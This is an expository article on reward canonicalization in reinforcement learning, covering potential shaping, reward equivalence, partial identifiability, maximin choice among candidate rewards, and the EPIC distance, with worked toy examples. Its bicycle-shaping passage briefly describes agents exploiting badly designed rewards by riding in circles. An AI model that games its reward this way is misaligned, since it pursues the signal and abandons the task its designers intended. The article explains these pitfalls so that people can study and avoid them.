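# Reward canonicalization and worst-case choice among candidate reward functions

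## Reward functions, policies and when two rewards are equivalent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a value R(s, a, s') to each transition from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s'. Reward functions that look very different can rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers agree on which of two days was warmer. Reward canonicalization replaces each reward function with a single representative of its equivalence class, called the canonical form. Researchers developed the technique to measure how far apart two reward functions are, ignoring differences that don't affect behaviour.

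A planner often doesn't know which reward function is right and has only a set of candidates. A cautious planner may then make a worst-case choice using maximin, which picks the policy whose lowest value across the candidates is highest. Maximin compares values computed under different candidates, so each candidate's zero point and scale matter. Canonical forms standardize roughly these properties. Whether they do so in a way that a cautious planner should accept depends on which changes to a reward function leave the ranking of behaviour unchanged.

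### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a sequential decision problem. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities τ(s, a) for the next state after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward, and the policy value J(π) is the average of V over the starting states, weighted by their probabilities.

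For example, consider a toy problem (not from the literature) in which a courier starts at a depot, with γ = 0.9. The road leads straight home and earns 3. A footpath leads home half of the time, earning 10, and into a ditch the other half, earning 0. From the ditch the courier can only go home, for a reward of −2. Once home, the courier stays there and earns nothing more. The road is worth 3 and the footpath is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × (−2)) = 4.1, so taking the footpath is the better policy.

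The occupancy measure of a policy gives a second way to get 4.1. It lists the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each transition. For the path policy, the entries are 0.5 for depot to home, 0.5 for depot to ditch, 0.45 for ditch to home, and 8.55 for the endless stay at home. Multiplying each entry by its transition's reward and adding the products again gives 4.1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as J(π) = η · R, where η is the occupancy measure. Since η depends only on the policy and the environment, J is linear in R. Most of the theory of equivalent rewards follows from this linearity.

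### Potential shaping

Engineers often add extra rewards to a task so that an agent learns faster, but the agent can then learn to collect those rewards instead of completing the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the rider earns more by circling indefinitely than by reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported a simulated cyclist that rode in circles around its starting point because they had rewarded progress toward the goal and had not penalized riding away from it.

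The repair is to subtract exactly as much reward for going back as the agent gains by going forward. Potential shaping does this by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from s to s', where Φ, the potential, can be any function of states. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, and that no other additive change is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment.

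The useful half of the theorem has a short proof. Along a trajectory s0, s1, s2, … the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

Each bracket leaves a positive term that the next bracket cancels. After n steps only γ^n Φ(sn) − Φ(s0) remains, and as n grows the part with γ^n shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. So every trajectory that starts in s0 loses exactly Φ(s0), no matter where it goes afterwards. Averaging over trajectories gives V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), and averaging over starting states gives

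J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s0)] for every policy π.

The subtracted amount doesn't depend on π, because the agent has no influence on where it starts. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies and the differences between their values, which is a stronger result than the theorem. The terms cancel within each trajectory, so the result holds for any transition probabilities.

If Φ is 2 at the depot, 10 in the ditch and 0 at home, the courier's reward for taking the road becomes 3 − 2 = 1. The reward for taking the path becomes 10 − 2 = 8 if it leads home and 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 if it leads into the ditch, and the reward for climbing out becomes −2 − 10 = −12. The individual rewards have changed by different amounts, but the value of the road is now 1 and the value of the path is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.45 × (−12) = 2.1, so both values have fallen by 2, the potential of the depot.

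Shaping terms are the only additions to a reward that are safe in every environment, meaning that they never change which policies are optimal. To see why, suppose that the discounted total of an added term differs between two trajectories from the same state. If the agent's actions decide which of the two it follows, and the original reward is zero everywhere, then every policy is optimal before the term is added and some are not optimal afterwards. The discounted total of a safe term must therefore depend only on the starting state, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that any such term is a shaping term. It also showed that partial knowledge of the environment often does not make any other additions safe. For example, a designer may know that the world is a grid with no jumps between distant squares, but not know where the walls are. Shaping is still the only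 safe addition, as long as the agent might have separate actions for reaching any two different next states.

### Where episodes end

The leftover term γ^n Φ(sn) vanishes only if the process goes on forever. If an episode stops after n steps, the term remains and depends on the final state, which the policy influences. In undiscounted episodes (γ = 1), it doesn't even shrink with time. Klassen's slides therefore require the potential at the final state to be zero when γ = 1.

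Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the condition is needed with discounting too, and gave a counterexample with two goals. One goal has reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other has reward 100 and potential 10. Shaping raises the rewards to 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal whose original reward is 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Grześ proposed setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory ends, including when time runs out.

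The proof for endless processes, where Φ can be anything, is consistent with this if the ending is modelled as a state that the agent never leaves. An agent that stays forever in a final state g keeps collecting the shaping term (γ − 1)Φ(g). From step n on, the discounted sum of these terms is −γ^n Φ(g), which cancels the leftover γ^n Φ(g). If the episode stops at g, the agent never collects these terms, so the leftover remains.

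The same caution applies to adding a constant c to every reward. In a discounted process that never ends, this is a case of shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, and it raises every policy's value by c/(1 − γ). It is not a case of shaping when episodes end, because longer episodes collect the constant more often. For example, if the courier's episode ends at home, subtracting 3 from the reward for each move lowers the road's value to 0 and the path's to 4.1 − 3 × 1.45 = −0.25, which reverses their ranking.

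### Redistribution, scaling and the policy-ordering theorem

Shaping is harmless in every environment, and more changes become harmless once the environment is fixed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced S'-redistribution, which is any change that moves reward among the possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each state and action the same. On the courier's path, for example, the rewards could be 6 for arriving home and 4 for landing in the ditch, instead of 10 and 0. The average is 5 either way, so the path is still worth 4.1. The return of a single trip changes, however, from 10 to 6 if the courier arrives home and from −1.8 to 2.2 if the courier lands in the ditch. S'-redistribution also permits any change to the rewards of transitions with probability zero.

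Positive scaling multiplies the reward function by a constant c > 0. This multiplies every policy's value by c, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

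The proof again rests on linearity. If two rewards order all policies the same way, then J1 must be an increasing function of J2, and because both are linear in the occupancy measure, J1 = aJ2 + b with a > 0. Scaling accounts for a, and shaping with a potential of −b on the starting states and zero elsewhere accounts for b. To find all rewards that give exactly the same J, Skalse and Abate count dimensions. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward averaged over next states is a vector of |S||A| numbers. The occupancy measures contain |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 independent vectors, so the reward vector can change in |S| − 1 independent directions without changing any policy's value. Shaping with potentials that average to zero over the starting states also gives |S| − 1 independent directions, so it accounts for all such changes. S'-redistribution accounts for the differences between rewards that disappear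 when averaging over next states.

Two rewards are equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies. Suppose the courier can also take a taxi home for a reward of 1, so that the ranking is path, road, taxi. If the taxi's reward rises to 3.5, the path is still optimal but the taxi now ranks above the road, a change that no mix of shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling could produce. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues characterized the changes that preserve optimal policies. The reward can be changed in any way for which some new value function ψ exists such that the originally optimal actions achieve ψ(s) exactly and all other actions fall short of it, by any amount. Preserving the optimal policies is enough for a planner that will certainly find an optimum. Practical learning algorithms may not find one, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent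 to preserve the entire order. The ranking below the top also matters for a maximin planner, because the policy it chooses need not be optimal under any single candidate.

### What behaviour and preferences leave open

So far we have assumed that the reward function is known. In many applications nobody can write it down, and a learning algorithm has to infer it from data about people. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour, while other methods use people's comparisons between examples of behaviour. Either way, several reward functions fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. This is called partial identifiability.

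How much about the reward remains undetermined depends on the data and on how we assume the data relate to the reward. The simplest assumption is that the observed person acts optimally. A Boltzmann-rational person instead picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and β sets how strongly value affects the choice. A maximum-causal-entropy policy maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward when the data are unlimited and the assumed relationship is correct.

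| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Every change that preserves the optimal policies |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy, with a known noise level | Shaping; S'-redistribution |
| Exact total reward of complete trajectories | Shaping with potential zero at the starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
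| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with one common potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same, and positive scaling |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions only |

The last row is surprising because it leaves almost nothing open. A fragment can be a single transition or empty, so a comparison can set one reward directly against zero. Noise also helps, because if people err more often when two options are close in value, the error rate reveals how close they are. Such data would fix the reward's zero and its unit. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. Without noise, the learner gets only the order of the fragments. In some environments, any change to the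 reward that keeps this order and keeps zero at zero then goes undetected, and such a change can alter which policy is optimal.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless in the fixed environment where the learning took place. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a learner that correctly models a person as Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximizing will recover the true ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate had already shown that a wrong guess about the noise level doesn't change the ordering, because it only rescales the reward. But in their 2024 paper they found that even a slightly wrong discount or transition model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

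Moving to a new environment is a problem even for a learner with a perfect model of the person. In the courier example, a reward of 6 for reaching home by the path and 4 for ending in the ditch is equivalent to the original when the two outcomes are equally likely. If rain washes out the path so that it leads home only 30% of the time, the two rewards favor different routes. Under the original reward, the path is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−1.8) = 1.74, less than the road's 3. Under the redistributed reward, it is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2.2 = 3.34, more than the road. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the transition probabilities of a state and action change, S'-redistribution in the old environment can give that state and action any expected reward in the new one. Data that are the same under every S'-redistribution therefore put no limit on those expected rewards.

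Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), concludes that we should expect the ambiguity of inferred rewards to be irreducible, since people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. A planner can account for this ambiguity by keeping a set of candidate rewards. Some candidates conflict, like the courier's two rewards after the rain. Others differ only by a potential or a scale factor, which doesn't affect a planner with a single reward but can change a worst-case choice.

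## How equivalent rewards lead to different worst-case choices

Shaping or scaling one candidate reward can change a maximin planner's choice, as a small made-up example shows. The planner chooses once among three policies, A, B and C, and has two candidate rewards, R1 and R2. It may also choose at random between policies, in which case the mix's value under each reward is the average of the policies' values, weighted by their probabilities.

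| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value under R1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Value under R2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The worst-case values are 2 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, so the planner picks B. Randomizing among the options can't raise the worst case above 5, because no option is worth more than 5 under R2.

Shaping R2 with a potential of −3 in the starting state and 0 at the end adds 3 to each of its values, which become 5, 8 and 7. B's worst case is now 6, under R1 instead of R2. The planner can improve on that by choosing A with probability p and B otherwise, which is worth 6 + 4p under R1 and 8 − 3p under R2. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 2/7, which gives a worst case of 50/7, or about 7.14.

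Other equivalent versions of R2 lead to other choices, with R1 the same throughout:

| Version of R2 | Its values for A, B, C | Maximin choice | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 5, 4 | B | 5 |
| Original plus 3 | 5, 8, 7 | 2/7 A, 5/7 B | 7.14 |
| Original plus 8 | 10, 13, 12 | A | 10 |
| Original doubled | 4, 10, 8 | 40% A, 60% B | 7.6 |

Every version of R2 ranks B first, C second and A last, and all versions rank the mixes in the same order. The worst-case values are on different scales, so their rise doesn't mean that the planner is doing better. On the original scale of R2, the four choices are worth 5, 4.14, 2 and 3.8. If R2 is the true reward, adding 8 to it makes the planner switch from the best policy to the worst.

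Each policy can be drawn as a point on a graph, with its value under R1 on one axis and its value under R2 on the other. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that when a planner may randomize, the achievable points form a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides. Here it is a triangle with corners A, B and C. Maximin selects the point in the triangle whose smaller coordinate is largest. Adding a constant to R2 slides the triangle along one axis, and doubling R2 stretches it, so maximin selects a different point.

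### Shaping can make any efficient policy win

In the example, adding any amount k between 1 and 8 to R2 gives A a probability of (k − 1)/7, so someone could get the planner to adopt any mix of A and B by choosing k. The same holds in general, by a short argument worked out here rather than taken from the literature.

Take any policy π\* and any set of candidates R1, R2, and so on. Shape each candidate Ri with a potential equal to Ji(π\*) in the starting states and zero elsewhere. This subtracts from every policy's value the value that the candidate gives to π\*:

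Ji'(π) = Ji(π) − Ji(π\*).

π\* now has a value of 0 under every candidate, so its worst case is 0. Another policy can have a worst case above 0 only if it is better than π\* under every candidate. If no such policy exists, π\* is a maximin choice.

Qiu and colleagues call a policy weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy beats it under every reward. Here, "efficient" means weakly Pareto optimal. In one of their examples, one option scores 0.8 and 0.2 under two rewards, and another scores 0.8 and 0.7. The first option is efficient because nothing beats it under both rewards, although the second is never worse. Subtracting the first option's values from both rewards leaves the first with 0 and 0 and the second with 0 and 0.5, so they tie with a worst case of 0. For π\* to be the only winner, every other policy must be strictly worse than π\* under at least one candidate.

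Shaping can't make maximin choose a policy that another policy beats under every candidate. If there are finitely many candidates, the better policy still beats the other under each one after any shifts and positive rescalings, so its worst case remains higher. In the example, B beats C under both candidates, so maximin never chooses C. Without a rule for setting each candidate's zero point, though, maximin doesn't decide among A, B and their mixes.

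In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) used candidate rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the designer encodes the features as all zero for one of two actions, a worst-case planner always selects that action unless the other is better under every candidate. They considered this behaviour clearly undesirable because the zero of a feature encoding is typically arbitrary.

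An added constant should be able to change the maximin choice when the rewards have a common meaning. If R1 and R2 both measured something like money, adding 3 to R2 would mean that things go better if R2 is true, and a cautious planner would be right to worry less about that case. But observed behaviour and comparisons between complete trajectories determine total reward only up to a constant, so nothing in the data makes the original R2 more correct than R2 plus 8. Engineers face this problem when they train several reward models on comparisons between answers to a prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that each model can add its own constant for each prompt, and that if the constants differ, the minimum across models is "meaningless".

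### Changes of unit, and the contrast with expected value

Rescaling can affect the worst-case choice just as much. Multiplying the original R2 by any factor between 1.2 and 5 makes some mix of A and B the worst-case choice, with a different factor for each mix. More generally, if an efficient policy has a positive value under every candidate, dividing each candidate by the value it gives the policy makes the policy worth 1 under all of them. A rival could then have a higher worst case only by beating the policy under every candidate, which its efficiency rules out.

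However, whether the unit matters depends on where the zero is. If we subtract 10 from R2, its values become −8, −5 and −6. R1 has no negative values, so R2 always gives the worst case, and the planner picks B even if we then multiply R2 by any positive number.

Qiu and colleagues fixed the zero point of each reward, then studied its scale. Their rule measures how far each policy falls short of a point just above the best achievable value for each reward. It multiplies each shortfall by a positive weight and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. They proved that varying the weights alone produces every efficient policy and no others. They count this as an advantage because users in their setting choose the weights to express how much each objective matters. When a learning algorithm produces the candidate rewards, the same range of outcomes is possible, but the scale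 of each reward may be an accident of training.

A planner that maximizes expected value needs the candidate rewards to have comparable units but not comparable zeros, while a maximin planner needs both. Suppose an expected-value planner gives each candidate a probability of one half. With the original rewards, A is worth 6, B is worth 5.5 and C is worth 2, so the planner picks A. Adding 3 to R2 raises all three averages by 1.5, so it still picks A. In general, adding a constant bi to each candidate, with weights wi, adds the sum of wi × bi to the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. Doubling a reward, however, has the same effect on the choice as doubling the odds that it is the true one. Doubling the original R2 changes the averages to 7, 8 and 4, so the planner switches to B.

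A duality result explains the difference. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that when the candidates form a convex set, maximizing over policies and minimizing over rewards can be done in either order. The best worst-case value equals the lowest optimal value for any single reward in the set. A list of candidates becomes a convex set if we add all their weighted averages, which doesn't change any policy's worst case. Maximin therefore gives the same value as expected-value planning under the least favorable weights.

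In the example, the least favorable weights initially give R2 all the weight. After adding 3 to R2, they become 3/7 for R1 and 4/7 for R2, and A and B both average 50/7. After doubling R2, they are 3/5 and 2/5. Shifts don't affect the choice if the weights are fixed, but in maximin the weights depend on the shifts.

### When the planner recomputes the worst case later

So far the planner has made one decision. In a longer problem, it may choose a plan at the start and then solve the maximin problem again in each state it reaches, counting only future rewards. Shaping lowers the value of continuing from state s by Φ(s), so each candidate's zero point can differ from state to state.

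Adding a step before the choice among A, B and C shows the consequences. At the start, the planner can either leave, which earns 4 under both candidates, or continue to a junction, which earns 0. At the junction it chooses A, B or C, with their original values and no discounting. The plan with the best worst case is to continue and take B, which earns at least 5.

Shaping R2 with a potential of −8 at the junction and zero everywhere else makes the move to the junction earn −8, and A, B and C then earn 10, 13 and 12. The totals from the start are still 2, 5 and 4, so the best plan is to go on and take B. But when the planner reaches the junction and recomputes, it no longer counts the −8. It compares 10, 6 and 0 under R1 with 10, 13 and 12 under R2, and takes A because A has the highest worst case. Measured from the start, going on and taking A has a worst case of 2, which is lower than the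 4 from leaving at once.

The planner can prevent this reversal by keeping a running total of the reward it has earned under each candidate. Including the −8 already earned restores the totals of 2, 5 and 4. This works for any potential because the shaping terms already collected and those still to come add up to the constant −Φ(s0).

Keeping an account doesn't prevent every reversal, and some aren't caused by shaping. Suppose a planner sees the result of a fair coin toss and then chooses between a bold and a safe option. The safe option always earns 4. The bold option earns 10 under R1 and 0 under R2 if the coin lands heads, and 0 under R1 and 10 under R2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, the plan to choose the bold option either way has an expected reward of 5 under both candidates. After the toss, the bold option's worst case is 0 whichever way the coin lands. A planner that recomputes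 at that point therefore always chooses the safe option and earns 4, even though its original plan was worth more under both candidates.

The reversal occurs because the same candidate must be true whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, R2's low value after heads comes with a high value after tails. After the toss, the planner looks for the worst candidate in one branch alone. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2021) analyzes this for a decision maker whose utility function is uncertain. They call a problem time consistent if a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later stage. They showed that time consistency can fail when the candidate utilities don't depend on what has happened so far, and that it holds, under some technical conditions, when the worst-case utility can differ after each history.

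The property that guarantees this is called rectangularity. Roughly, it means that the worst case for the whole problem can be built from separate worst cases for its parts. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) found it sufficient for time consistency in the related problem of choosing with a set of probability distributions, provided that all observations are possible. In the coin example, rectangularity would require adding a candidate that agrees with R2 after heads and with R1 after tails. Being bold would then have a worst case of 0 from the start, so the planner would become consistent by giving up the better plan and choosing the safe option both before and after the toss.

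### When the minimum is taken at every step

Many algorithms use rectangularity because it makes planning easier. Ordinary planning works backward through the states and picks the best action in each. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), rectangularity allows the minimization to proceed state by state too, but without it one can't generally rely on value functions. For uncertain rewards, the simplest version replaces the reward at each step with the lowest any candidate gives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this with taking the minimum of a trajectory's total reward across candidates, and noted that the per-step minimum is more conservative because it can come from a different candidate at each step.

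Gadot and colleagues worked out that if the candidates are not rectangular, such a method gives the correct answer for a larger set, the smallest rectangular set that contains them all. With two candidates, R1 and R2, and 20 states, that set includes every way of using R1 in some states and R2 in the others, which makes more than a million rewards. Planning for all of them can make the agent much too cautious. Gadot and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never approaches its destination.

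The shaping terms also stop cancelling when the minimum is taken at each step. If the minimum comes from a shaped candidate when the agent enters a state and from an unshaped one when it leaves, or vice versa, only one of that state's two shaping terms enters the total.

The courier from the previous section shows how far this can go. Let one candidate be the courier's original reward and the other its shaped version. Both value the footpath 1.1 above the road. The step-by-step minima are as follows:

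| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to home | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Footpath to home | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Footpath to ditch | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Ditch to home | −2 | −12 | −12 |

With these minima the road is worth 1, and the footpath is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.45 × (−12) = −1.4. The planner takes the road, although the footpath is better under both candidates. It subtracts the ditch's potential when the courier leaves the ditch but never adds it when the courier enters. A planner that minimizes over totals gets worst cases of 1 for the road and 2.1 for the footpath, so it chooses the footpath. If all candidates are equivalent, a policy with a higher total than another under one candidate has a higher total under all of them, so its lowest total is higher too. Maximin over totals therefore picks a policy that ranks first under every candidate.

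S'-redistribution causes a similar problem if the planner takes the minimum separately for each next state. Suppose one candidate has the original footpath rewards of 10 and 0, and the other has the redistributed rewards of 6 and 4. Both average 5, but the minima for the two next states are 6 and 0, which average 3. The penalty for leaving the ditch then lowers the footpath's value to 2.1, below the road's 3. Taking the minimum of the candidates' expected rewards for each state and action avoids this problem, but doesn't restore the cancellation of shaping terms.

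The junction problem combines all of these effects. With the original R2, the planner goes on to B whether it minimizes over totals, recomputes at the junction or takes the minimum at every step. With a potential of −8 at the junction, a planner that minimizes over totals and sticks to its plan still takes B, but one that recomputes takes A. A planner that takes the minimum at every step leaves at once, because its minimum reward for going on is −8 and its minima for A, B and C are then 10, 6 and 0, for totals of 2, −2 and −8.

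When only the reward is uncertain, a planner can avoid step-by-step minima with a modest amount of computation. Each policy value is linear in the occupancy measure, so maximin over a finite list of candidates is a linear program that finds the occupancy measure with the largest v such that every candidate gives a value of at least v. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a linear-programming method of this kind for their minimum over whole trajectories. If the planner then follows the policy it chose at the start, potentials in later states don't affect its choice. The choice still depends on the constant that shaping adds to each candidate's total and on each candidate's scale.

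## EPIC: removing shaping without knowing the environment

If each reward function were converted to a standard form, arbitrary potentials could no longer decide a maximin planner's choice. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed such a form in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* to measure how close a learned reward function is to the true one.

The usual way to test a learned reward was to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaved. Training is slow, and bad behaviour may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A policy can also behave well when the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

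Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions directly, using a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC first replaces each reward with a canonical form that is the same for all shaped versions of that reward, then measures how strongly the two canonical forms correlate. Neither step uses the environment's transition probabilities, so a designer can judge a reward before knowing where the agent will operate. If there is no true reward to compare with, Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering rewards learned by different methods, because they think a large cluster is more likely to be correct.

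### The canonical form

The designer first chooses a probability distribution over states and another over actions. Let S and S' be independent draws from the state distribution, and let A be a draw from the action distribution. The canonical form of R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

Write M(s) for E[R(s, A, S')], the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random next state, and m for the average of M(s) over all states. The formula then becomes

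C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γm.

Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s). It lowers M(s) by the same amount, so subtracting M(s) cancels the change. Shaping also raises every reward for arriving in s' by γΦ(s'), and γM(s') falls by the same amount, cancelling the increase. M(s) and M(s') also change by multiples of the mean potential, which the last term, −γm, cancels. With this term, adding a constant to every reward also has no effect on the result.

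The canonical form is itself a shaped version of R. Gleave and colleagues use this fact without writing out the potential, but a little algebra gives it:

Φ(s) = E[R(s, A, S')] + γ/(1 − γ) · E[R(S, A, S')] = M(s) + γ/(1 − γ) · m.

Substituting this into γΦ(s') − Φ(s) gives γM(s') − M(s) − γm, since the constant term (γ − 1) · γ/(1 − γ) · m equals −γm.

Φ(s) is the value of s to an agent that acts at random in an imaginary world where every step sends it to a random state. Starting from s, the agent expects M(s) on the first step and m on each later step, and the discounted later rewards γm + γ²m + … add up to γ/(1 − γ) · m. Because Φ(s) is this value, the canonical rewards for leaving any one state average zero under the chosen distributions. No other shaped version of R has this property, so it picks out one representative.

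In a made-up example, a taxi driver works in two districts, the centre and the suburbs. The discount factor is γ = 0.5, and the state distribution makes the districts equally likely. The reward for a trip depends only on where it starts and ends. The second reward in the table is the first plus shaping from a potential of 8 in the centre and 0 in the suburbs.

| Trip | Original reward | Shaped twin | Canonical form of both |
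|---|---|---|---|
| Centre to centre | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Centre to suburbs | 2 | −6 | −5 |
| Suburbs to centre | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Suburbs to suburbs | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Under the original reward, trips from the centre average 6, trips from the suburbs average 2, and the overall average is 4. The canonical reward for a trip within the centre is 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 5. Under the twin, the three averages are 0, 4 and 2, and the same trip gets 6 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 − 0.5 × 2 = 5. The original reward makes the centre look like the better place to start a trip and the twin makes the suburbs look better, but the canonical form removes this difference.

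Any choice of the two distributions removes shaping, but different choices give different canonical forms. The choice also affects how much an error in a learned reward for one transition distorts the canonical rewards of other transitions, since the error enters the averages. Gleave and colleagues showed that this distortion is proportional to the probability of drawing the action and next state of the transition with the error, so they recommend broad distributions. In large environments, they estimate the averages from random samples.

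### From canonical forms to a distance

The second step needs a coverage distribution, which says how much each transition counts in the comparison. If ρ is the correlation between the two canonical forms over this distribution, the EPIC distance is their Pearson distance,

D(R1, R2) = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Computing a correlation involves subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so adding a constant to either variable or multiplying it by a positive number has no effect. Since the first step removed shaping, two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling are at distance 0.

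If all four taxi trips count equally, the original reward and its twin have a correlation of 0.59 before canonicalization, so their Pearson distance is 0.46. After canonicalization, the distance is 0. A simpler reward that gives 2 for every trip ending in the centre has canonical values of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Their correlation with the original's canonical form is 0.97, so the EPIC distance is 0.12.

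EPIC is a pseudometric, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but different rewards can be at distance 0. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to evaluate, for example because it requires asking people. Researchers can build a proxy within a known distance of the true reward, then compare many learned rewards with the proxy. Each learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus the proxy's distance from the true reward.

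Dividing each canonical form by its root-mean-square size and taking half the root-mean-square difference between the results gives the same distance. EPIC therefore implicitly gives each reward a unit as well as a standard shape, and the taxi driver's unit is √17, or about 4.1. This version is exact when the coverage distribution draws states and actions independently from the distributions used for the canonical form. Gleave and colleagues also allow other coverage distributions, but Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this breaks some of the theoretical results.

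### What a small distance guarantees

Let πA and πB be optimal policies for the rewards RA and RB. If RA is the true reward, following πB instead of πA has a regret of

JA(πA) − JA(πB) ≤ 16 K ‖RA‖ D(RA, RB) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖RA‖ is the root-mean-square size of RA under the coverage distribution. At every time step, each of the two policies makes any transition at most K times as likely as the coverage distribution does, so a smaller K means better coverage. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount below 1. With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions.

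The number 16 is the product of two factors of 4. After scaling to size 1, the canonical forms differ by at most 2D on average. Along either policy's path, the average difference can be up to K times larger, and summing over time divides by 1 − γ. Adding the bounds for the two policies gives 4KD/(1 − γ). Converting back to the units of RA multiplies this by the size of RA's canonical form, which is at most 4‖RA‖ because the form has four terms, each no larger than RA.

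The bound can be very loose. Suppose the taxi driver starts in the centre and chooses where each trip ends. With uniform coverage, K is 8 and the size of the original reward is about 5.5. For the simpler reward at distance 0.12, the bound allows a regret of up to about 171. But the best policy is worth only 18 more than the worst, and the actual regret is 0 because staying in the centre is optimal under both rewards. The distance would have to be below about 0.013 for the bound to rule anything out.

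The bound is still useful because it implies that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, in every environment that the coverage distribution covers. Gleave and colleagues proved a similar result for continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards change smoothly. Without smoothness, two rewards could differ only along the path that a policy takes, which random sampling would almost never hit.

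Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance between rewards, however large, can guarantee a minimum regret in arbitrary environments. For example, if rewards depend only on states and the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and a wrong reward does no harm.

### Experiments

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC against two baselines they devised. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) takes the smallest distance from any shaped and rescaled version of one reward to the other reward, then divides it by the corresponding distance from a reward of zero. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the two rewards' totals over whole episodes. ERC works when all episodes start in the same state, since shaping then changes every total by the same constant. With several starting states, a large enough potential can push the ERC distance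 close to 0 or 1, whatever the original rewards were.

In a grid of nine squares, EPIC gave a distance of 0.27 between two rewards called Path and Cliff. The two have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends to, so a test based only on a trained agent's behavior could find them equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, however, the best policy under Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from squares with a penalty of 4.

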